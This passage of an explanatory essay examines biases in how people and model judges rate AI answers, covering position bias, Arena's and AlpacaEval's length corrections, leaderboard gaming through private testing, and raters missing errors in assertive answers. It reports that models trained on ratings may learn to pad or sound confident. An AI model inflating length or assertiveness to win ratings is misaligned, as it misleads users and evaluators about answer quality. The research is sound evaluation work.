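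A single γ also assumes that order affects every judge equally. Katoch and colleagues found substantial variation between judges and gave each its own adjustment. They argue that random order can't remove biases that differ in direction from judge to judge. This seems too pessimistic for position bias, since random order puts each answer in a judge's favoured place half the time, whichever place that is.

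### Counting a reversed verdict as a tie

Zheng and colleagues proposed a rule that many researchers follow. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the verdict reverses, the pair counts as a tie.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts in both orders, and A wins 70 times when first and 50 times when second. In the simplest pattern that fits, A wins both times on 50 prompts, B wins both times on 30, and whichever answer comes first wins on the other 20. If those 20 count as ties worth half a win each, A scores 60%, the same as its average over the two orders. Treating reversed verdicts as ties in this way never changes the overall win rate, because each answer wins one of the two comparisons. Leaving the ties out would raise A's score to 62.5%.

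That difference can be far larger when reversals are common. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), presentation order determined the choice on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Handling those items differently changed a run's result by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

The rule also discards the reason for the tie. A judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties, and so does a judge that finds every pair equally good. The designer should report how many verdicts reversed, and whether they favored the first or second position, separately from declared ties. The judge also needs to be able to declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices how many pairs are really equal. A 60–40 split could mean that there are no ties, or that half the pairs are ties and the rest split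 30–20.

If a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, one pass in each order may not be enough to show which answer it prefers. If A has a 70% chance of winning when shown first and a 50% chance when shown second, and the two verdicts are independent, A wins both passes with a probability of 35% and B wins both with a probability of 15%. The verdict reverses in the other 50% of cases, so the most likely result is a tie, even though the judge favours A overall. Repeating both orders many times would show the preference.

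Repetition doesn't help if the judge is perfectly steady. Suppose it would score A at 6.3 and B at 6.0, but it adds half a point to whichever comes first. With A first, A wins by 6.8 to 6.0. With B first, B wins by 6.5 to 6.3. Under the rule, this is a tie every time, because A's real lead is smaller than the bonus for coming first. If A led by 0.3 on every prompt, the two models would look equal however many prompts the designer added. Averaging the scores from both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 6.55 for A and 6.25 for B, which recovers the 0.3 lead. This only works if the judge's scores are fine enough to register that difference.

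## Length and formatting

Swapping the order of two answers cancels the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't remove the effect of length. Length can also sway a rater who sees only one answer. A long answer looks as though more work went into it, and it is more likely to mention what the rater hoped to read. A rater who skims the four wrong paragraphs about the aircraft wing may reward their thoroughness without checking whether the two streams of air really meet.

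A rater who scores a single answer has to decide how long it should be, while in a comparison the longer answer can make the shorter one look thin. But comparison could also lead raters to penalize padding, since they can see when one answer takes 300 more words to make the same point.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested model judges in both formats and found that distractor features, such as wordiness, swayed them more when they chose between answers than when they scored them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests one reason. The average gap between two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of ten when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini was, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When asked to choose, both judges still picked winners, but they often picked differently when asked again. The experiment didn't vary length, but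 length could easily decide the choice when a judge sees so little other difference between the answers.

Arena and SEAL Showdown, a similar site from the data company Scale AI, collect people's choices between answers but no scores. Their votes show how often people prefer the longer answer in a comparison, but not whether the same people would favour it more or less when scoring.

### Arena's correction

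In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked higher on Chatbot Arena than everyday experience suggested it should, and Claude ranked lower. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by the research group behind the site, blamed length and formatting for part of this. The group added both to the Bradley–Terry model, in the same way that an analyst can add a term for position:

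log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × difference in lists + γ₃ × difference in headers + γ₄ × difference in bold type

The length difference is relative:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40, so the same 20-token gap counts for much more between short answers. LMSYS calculated the other three differences the same way. The regression estimates the γs and the strengths together. A model's corrected strength predicts how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

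An invented example shows the size of the adjustment. Model A's answers have 600 words, model B's have 300, and A wins 65% of the time. The length difference is 300/900, or one third. If the length coefficient is 1.5, then

observed log-odds = ln(65/35) = 0.62

part due to length = 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.50

corrected log-odds = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12

which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Most of A's lead has gone. If A had won 65% with the shorter answers, the same correction would have raised its rate to about 75%.

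The battles between A and B alone couldn't have produced the 1.5. If A always writes twice as much as B, the same votes could result from A being strong or from voters strongly preferring length. Separating the two explanations requires battles in which the lengths vary, which show whether A wins less often when it writes 350 words. The regression pools that information across all the models and fits one coefficient for all of them.

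These are the coefficients that LMSYS reported:

| Correction for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled each difference before fitting, so the 0.249 isn't on the same scale as the invented 1.5. If the rescaling gave every difference a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win an otherwise even comparison 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, compared with about 3 for one standard deviation more bold type. Formatting looks more important when the regression omits length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the regression attributes length's effect to them.

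Five models had shared sixth place before the correction. Afterwards they were far apart:

| Model | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and ChatGPT-4o stayed first. The post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

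In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the regression, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, but in the regression the coefficient was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the very positive answers' advantage presumably came from other factors, such as their length or the models that wrote them. The emoji count had almost no effect.

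Arena seems to have since made the correction its normal practice, with an exception for web search. In August 2025 it returned its leaderboard for web-search answers to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. It was still maintaining style-controlled data for text in 2026, when a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from it. If the effect of length differs between search and chat, it may well also differ within chat, between a request for an essay and a request for a date, and a single coefficient for all chat would hide that difference by averaging over both.

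According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also used reward models based on its users' preferences to rank models since July 2026. If the votes are not corrected for length, these rankings could favor longer answers, as the voters do.

### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a site where people chat with a model of their choice and now and then get two replies, one from that model and one from a rival, with the names hidden. When the reply on the left was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, it won only 20% of the time. When it was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67%. (Users could also call a tie.)

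Scale's regression has terms for length, formatting and loading time. The last is there because both replies appear on screen as the models write them, so the user sees which is slower. One might expect people to dislike waiting, but they tended to prefer the slower reply. Scale suggests that they may unconsciously take the delay as a sign of more careful thought. The report gives no coefficients, but it does give each model's rank under each correction:

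| Model | Uncorrected | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest replies and lost the most from the length correction. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without headings or bold type, and it gained four places when Scale corrected for formatting alone.

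Correcting for loading time is risky. Scale found that the extra thinking that slows some models down helped on harder prompts, so a regression that removes the benefit of being slow may also remove some of the benefit of thinking.

### The same correction for a model judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had published a similar correction a few months before Arena's. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo judge a model's answers to 805 instructions against a fixed opponent's, which are also GPT-4 Turbo's. Their regression is

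log-odds that the model wins = difference in strength + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + adjustment for the instruction

Here the length difference is a plain subtraction. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once an answer is much longer than the other, additional words make hardly any difference. The last term accounts for the opponent being better at some instructions than at others. Each model gets its own φ, whereas Arena fits one coefficient for all models. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

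They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and comparing the win rates:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
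| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by more than 40 points. Correcting for length removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored higher when it wrote more.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's votes had no length correction at the time, and its voters also like long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favoured length more than people did, but the corrected ranking may still have some length bias. With only 38 models, chance could also explain some of the improvement.

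Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could exploit the length correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its good ones at full length. The model then loses whenever its answer is short, and the regression attributes those losses to length. When the researchers shortened GPT-4's answers this way, its win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. They then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the evidence for it is strong. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

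### Whether the correction removes real quality

The butchered answers lost because they had no content, but the regression attributed their losses to length. The same error can occur when nobody is cheating. A model that knows a lot about a topic will often write longer and better answers about it. If readers vote for those answers for their content, the length coefficient still rises because the longer answers won. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and more useful. In the invented example, model A's extra 300 words might have been a worked example that made everything clear. A would then have deserved its 65%, and the correction would have wrongly removed 12 points.

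The strength terms partly separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. If a model is better than its rivals by the same amount on every prompt, the regression can attribute its wins to its strength, even if its answers are also long. But the quality of a model's answers can vary between prompts, and its longer answers may really be better. In that case, the regression can overestimate voters' preference for length. It can also underestimate that preference if a model rambles when it is unsure, because the model will then lose with its longest answers.

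Defenders of the correction can reply that it estimates only which model would win if both answers were the same length. They can also point to GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 14 points when told to give more detail, although the instruction added nothing to its knowledge. If a ranking rewards that, developers will train their models to pad. Dubois and colleagues found that the open models that lost the most places under the correction had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits the suspicion that some developers had already done so.

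I'd be wrong to call all 14 points padding, however, since the detailed answers may have contained details worth having.

The judge was also a model, so the result is weak evidence of how people would have voted. Publishing both rankings, as LMSYS did, is sensible. If voters' preference for length is only partly justified, a model's fair position is somewhere between its positions in the two rankings.

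An experiment could narrow that range by varying only the length of answers. Researchers would list the claims and examples in each answer, then have editors write a shorter version that keeps everything on the list and a padded version that adds nothing to it. Other people would check both versions against the list. Each rater would see one version, chosen at random, next to the same rival answer. If the padded version won more often, raters would be favoring the extra words even though they added no content, and the difference in win rates would give the length coefficient directly. A coefficient of 0.6 rather than 1.5 would put model A's corrected win rate at about 60% rather than 53%.

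Having other raters score each version on its own would show whether comparison reduces or increases length bias, in both people and model judges. The experiment wouldn't settle how long an answer should be, because a compressed answer can be harder to follow even when it leaves nothing out. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Choosing models that blind voters like

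Hiding the names on Arena keeps a company's reputation out of the vote, but a developer can still tune a model to whatever else wins votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the public version to the site. Chen and colleagues found that the customised version dropped in rank once they corrected for length, formatting, emoji and tone, so some of its success was associated with those features. The public version tied for last among thirteen models on SEAL Showdown that September, but this is only weak evidence of what the customisation had added, because the voters were different and the rivals were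 newer.

Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. A developer could see how each version scored and publish only the best result.

The best of many scores will tend to overstate a model's strength even if the versions tested are identical, because every score contains some luck. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true strength on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between.

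The size of the advantage is disputed. Based on their simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread between versions that the researchers picked arbitrarily, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that the two identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting that margin.

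LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. Under its September 2025 rules, any developer may test several versions in private. The score of a model tested this way is marked "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after release, but LMArena (2025) doesn't say how many.

New votes remove the effect of luck but not of voters' taste. If a version won because voters enjoy long, cheerful answers, the next 2,000 voters will enjoy them too, and its lead will last. LMArena argues that any sizeable lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, which is true only if "better" means whatever voters prefer. The style correction helps with the features that Arena measures, but a developer with 27 versions can pick the one voters like without knowing why they like it, and the reason may be a feature the regression leaves out.

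## Confident and fluent answers before human raters

Arena can correct for length, lists and bold type because a program can count them, but how confident an answer sounds is harder to measure. If an editor cut answer B, the wrong one about wings, to the length of A, it would still sound more confident, and a rater who doesn't know the physics might mistake that confidence for knowledge.

Showing the rater both answers could reduce the advantage of confident wording, because a contradiction between them shows the rater what to check. In the wing example, that is whether the two streams of air meet. Showing both answers could also increase the advantage, because tone is the easiest difference to see. A rater can notice in seconds that A hedges and B doesn't, but may need ten minutes to find out what the air really does.

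### Accuracy and style as a weighted sum

Both predictions follow from a simple model in which a rater's approval depends on how accurate an answer is and how good it sounds:

approval = w_a × accuracy + w_s × style

The weights w_a and w_s stand for how strongly each quality influences the rater, and they may change with the format. Suppose A deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for style. B deserves 3 for accuracy, since parts of it are true, and 8 for style. With invented weights, approval works out like this:

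| Situation | Weight of accuracy | Weight of style | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer scored alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Compared, and the rater checks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Compared, but the rater can't check | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

Raters who score one answer at a time have little to check it against, so accuracy counts for little and B wins by 1.3 points. If they see both answers and look up the disputed claim, accuracy counts three times as much and A wins. If they see both but can't look up the claim, accuracy counts no more than when they score one at a time, but the contrast in tone makes style count more, and B's lead grows to 2.8 points.

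Subtracting one approval from the other shows what decides the winner:

A's lead = 6 × w_a − 5 × w_s

Answer A wins whenever the weight of accuracy is more than five sixths of the weight of style. If a format made raters more attentive to everything and doubled both weights, the gap between the answers would widen, but the winner would stay the same.

A real panel would include some raters who check and some who don't. If q is the share who check among raters who see both answers, A's average lead is 1.6q − 2.8(1 − q). A does better than under separate scoring once about 34% of them check, but it only comes out ahead on average at about 64%. If the raters vote instead of scoring, A needs just over half of them to check, because an easily impressed rater's vote counts the same as any other.

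The example is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody checks when scoring a single answer. A rater who sees only B could also look up the two streams and find the mistake without A. Comparison improves accuracy only if it makes raters more likely to check or helps them see where to look. It can't do that if both answers contain the same mistake. If A had also contained the claim that the streams meet again, the rater would have seen no conflict and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

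### The evaluability hypothesis

A psychological explanation for why people judge things differently when they see them together seems at first to favour comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary tended to offer more.

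Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the cover. Those who see both learn that one has twice as many entries, so they give more weight to the number of entries and less to the cover.

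Hsee found the same reversal with two applicants for a programming job. One had better grades, and the other had written 70 programs in the relevant language rather than 10. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that people who saw both applicants offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with better grades $31,200. People who saw only one applicant offered the experienced one $26,800 on average and the one with better grades $32,700.

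Two further experiments tested the explanation by changing how easy a quality was to evaluate. In the first, two television sets had ratings for picture clarity and for warranty. When both ratings were unexplained numbers, people valued the set with the clearer picture more highly whether they saw one set or two. When people learned that the warranty rating was a number of months, those who saw one set favoured the longer warranty, and the reversal appeared. In the second, students comparing two CD players preferred the one with less sound distortion, while those who saw only one player favoured the one that held more discs. This reversal disappeared when Hsee told students the best and worst distortion figures on the market, and both groups preferred the player with less distortion.

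Judging options one at a time can even lead people to value less more highly than more. In a later experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one dinner set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

Hsee and colleagues explicitly assume that people can see how each option does on a quality and know which direction is better. The students could read the number of entries on the page, and comparison only told them what the number meant. Raters of the wing answers can't read accuracy off the page. Seeing A and B together shows them that the answers disagree, but not which is right. So the hypothesis doesn't imply that accuracy will gain influence and help A when raters see both answers, even though accuracy is harder than fluency to judge from one answer.

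The amount of detail in an answer is more like the number of entries. Readers can see it at once but may not know how much to expect, so the hypothesis predicts that comparing answers will give detail more influence, which favours B.

Showing readers two answers together could make confidence matter more or less to their judgments. If they notice confidence immediately in a single answer, comparison should give other qualities more weight relative to it. But if they don't know how much hedging is normal in an explanation of aerodynamics, comparison would make A's hedging count against it.

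If an expert has already checked the answers, raters can see accuracy as easily as the number of entries. Suppose each answer comes with a count of the false claims the expert found, none in A and three in B. The hypothesis then applies directly, and comparison should help A. But the experiment with CD players suggests that raters might not need a second answer. A rater who sees only B, and learns that answers to such questions usually contain between zero and four false claims, already has a good idea of how bad three is.

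Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that such reversals don't show whether either way of judging is reliable. For factual questions, researchers can test this by counting how often each format favours the true answer. It is harder to tell which format judges tone better. Most people who ask a chatbot about wings see only one answer, so a difference in tone that decides a side-by-side vote may never matter to them.

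### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from human raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In some prompts, they also told the model to be either cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. In others, they asked for simple or complex language. The raters never saw these extra instructions.

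Three separate groups of crowd workers judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored their quality from 1 to 5, one marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and one rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. The scoring was side by side, meaning that workers saw two answers to the same prompt together and judged each one. Hosking and colleagues chose this format because RankME had found better agreement with it.

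The instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models made as well as how they sounded. The researchers therefore checked a subset of 300 answers for errors themselves, and used their own counts as an estimate of the true rates. This table gives the share of answers with a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
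| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more assertive the answers were, the more errors the researchers found and the fewer the crowd workers found. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they missed at least nine tenths of the errors in assertive answers, about four fifths in ordinary ones, and a little over two fifths in cautious ones.

Those proportions are imprecise because the researchers checked few answers of each kind. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between the two columns widens by only about 6 points from ordinary to assertive answers, which could easily be chance. It widens by about 17 points from cautious to assertive answers, with a standard error of nearly 8. The evidence that tone matters is therefore reasonable for cautious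 versus assertive answers, but weak for ordinary versus assertive ones.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of answers that refused to help from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of these figures, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, its answer included a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin.

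It isn't clear whether raters caught more real errors in the cautious answers. They might have read these answers more critically, or they might have distrusted hesitant wording and marked more errors whether or not the errors were real. The overall rates would look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to match each mark to a particular mistake and count the false alarms.

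The workers missed so much because they spent so little time checking. The instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. In the weighted sum, most of them probably belong in the third row of the table, where raters see two answers and have no time to check either.

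Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Raters may have rewarded an assertive tone, or they may have found good answers more assertive because they were good; Hosking and colleagues don't settle which. The hidden instructions help somewhat to separate these explanations, because the researchers chose them and the raters' opinions couldn't affect them. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest, and those written under the assertive one scored slightly higher than ordinary answers. But the cautious answers were often refusals or less informative, so their low scores aren't all due to tone.

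In an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors had little effect on the overall scores. One group of workers marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5, and a regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the user's text lowered it much less.

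Workers' general impressions of an answer also affected how they marked errors. To test attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two answers with an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked the replacement as irrelevant. They also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A good impression could plausibly have the opposite effect and lead people to overlook real errors.

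The way a task is set up can change how much accuracy affects ratings. Workers who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than scores from people who were asked only about quality. A designer who wants accuracy to count can therefore ask about errors first, though workers still need enough time to find them.

Training on human raters' scores might increase a model's assertiveness more than its quality. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Command 52B scored well while sounding less assertive, so quality and assertiveness don't have to rise together.

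All of these raters saw a second answer and still missed most of the errors. Seeing two answers is not enough to make people check facts. But nobody in the experiment scored an answer alone, so the raters might have done even worse without the second one.

### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues did vary the format. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, and had 13 crowd workers score the answers one at a time while another 13 chose between the two answers in each pair. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments into a verdict. This table compares the verdicts from the two formats:

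| | Choosers called a tie | Choosers preferred the first | Choosers preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal scores** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **First scored higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Second scored higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices produced the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. Most of the disagreements involved ties. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

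Some of the ties come from the procedure. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among raters, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.6 and 5.4 would count as a tie. The choosers could also declare a tie, but the instructions on their form were to use that option sparingly.

People also disagree when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one chooser with the majority of three others, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under that rule, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The second figure compares two panels of three, which ought to agree more closely than a panel and a single person, so the format may still have had some effect. But much of the 59% is probably ordinary disagreement between people about answers of similar quality.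 Where the formats picked opposite winners, the two answers' scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where the formats agreed. A single scorer typically differed from the panel by 1.08 points on the same answer.

According to the paper's abstract, the formats disagreed because people scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between two. If so, comparison would have reduced the appeal of answers that merely look impressive, as the optimistic prediction says. To investigate the disagreement, the researchers asked people to explain their judgments of answers to 50 instructions. The appendix prints six examples. Scores and choices disagree in three of them, but none of the three shows the pattern the abstract describes, and two show roughly the opposite.

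In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question and set strict rules about its length and how often it could name each person. The second answer broke most of these rules, and people who scored each answer alone gave it a 2 and the first answer a 4. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them said it made a riddle of the task and that the other answer was "kind of boring in comparison". In the other example, the instruction asked what the video game series *Age of Empires* is and supplied a passage about it. One answer summarised the passage, while the other copied it almost word for word until it ran out of space. All three people who compared the answers preferred the copy because it was more informative. Those who scored each answer alone gave the copy a 4 and the summary a 5, and one of them complained that the copy only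 repeated the input.

Both examples fit the pessimistic prediction. Scorers judged each answer against the instructions, while choosers noticed which one was livelier or fuller. But two examples that the researchers picked for illustration can't show which pattern is more common.

The full data don't support the claim about density either, if the number of different words is a fair measure of it. Answers that people scored 3 averaged 36.6 different words, and those they scored 7 averaged 37.1. Answers that people chose averaged 37.8, and those they rejected averaged 37.7. Neither format favoured longer answers, although all the answers were short, so length had less room to matter than on Arena.

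The two formats agreed in one example, which asked who had scored the most goals for Manchester United. One answer named Wayne Rooney, with 253, and the other named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414, and sounded just as sure. All three raters who compared the answers picked Rooney, and one mentioned having checked with Google. The raters who scored the answers separately gave Rooney a 7 and Chapman a 1. The fact took seconds to look up, so raters didn't need a comparison to catch this confident mistake.

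Bansal and colleagues have better evidence that the formats differ systematically. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training ratings, but people judged Alpaca's answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the score-trained model and 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, Alpaca's win rate rose 5 points with the score-trained model and about 4 with the choice-trained one.

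The choice-trained reward model had a clear advantage, of six points, only when people chose between answers. When people scored answers, the models differed by one point, which means little because each percentage, based on 553 instructions, has a standard error of up to 2 points. If scores and choices were noisy measurements of the same quality, the model that did better under one format should also have done better under the other. We can't tell from this result which qualities people rewarded when choosing but not when scoring.

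Seeing two answers together may change a rater's judgment even if the rater doesn't have to choose between them. In a smaller test, Bansal and colleagues collected scores for two answers shown together and compared them with scores for the same answers shown alone. The two sets of scores implied different preferences for 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see a pair, though this figure also includes ordinary disagreement and ties.

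Hosking and colleagues varied confidence but not format, and Bansal and colleagues varied format without controlling confidence, so deciding between the two predictions takes an experiment that varies both. Editors would write a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, with identical claims, and pair each version with the same rival. Some raters would score the answers alone and others would compare them. Only half of each group would have time and a search engine to check the claims. According to the weighted sum, confident wording should gain more from comparison when raters can't check, and lose some of its advantage when they can.

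### Two advocates or one

Research on debate is similar to this experiment. A person who doesn't know the answer to a question hears two advocates argue for different answers and then chooses one of the answers. In the usual control condition, often called consultancy, the person hears only one advocate, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a single advocate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The advocates were people, and they answered questions about a long text that they could read and the judges couldn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one advocate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as advocates. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without any help.

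These results favour the optimistic prediction, but they come from debates, where each debater knows what the other has claimed and has a reason to attack it. If the wing answers were a debate, A's advocate would say that no law makes the two streams meet and would challenge B's advocate to name one. A rater comparing two independent answers has to notice the conflict and think of that objection without help.

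Debate also reduces the difference in tone, because neither advocate has any reason to hedge. Suppose A's advocate presents the same explanation with enough assurance to earn 7 for style instead of 3. Even a rater who can't check the answers, and who gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 and style a weight of 0.8, now scores A at 7.4 and B at 7.0.

The comparison with a single advocate also exaggerates the danger of seeing only one answer. Judges in that condition hear an advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good chatbot is wrong much less often and isn't usually trying to defend a mistake. Debates also normally guarantee that one side is right, while two chatbot answers can both be wrong.

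A designer can borrow the useful part of debate by having someone write a short objection to each answer for raters to read. Raters would then know what to check even when they score one answer alone. But the objections could introduce their own bias, since a fluent, confident but mistaken objection might lower an answer's rating more than comparison with a four-paragraph rival would.

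## Confident and fluent answers before model judges

The crowd workers who overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. Lack of time can't explain a model judge's mistakes in the same way, because the model processes every word of both answers and extra computing costs little. But a model judge was trained on human writing and, usually, human ratings, so it could easily have acquired people's preference for a confident tone.

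In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the rating format makes this worse. They changed an answer's style but not its content, then measured how often the change reversed the judge's verdict when it compared two answers and when it scored each one separately.

### Rewording the losing answer

The judges were four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two had 3 billion parameters each, and two had 70 billion or more. The researchers chose these models because they provide the probability of each possible reply. For a comparison, the judge saw the answers in both orders and could choose either one or a tie. The researchers then combined the probabilities from the two orders. For a score, they averaged the numbers from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability that the judge would reply with it.

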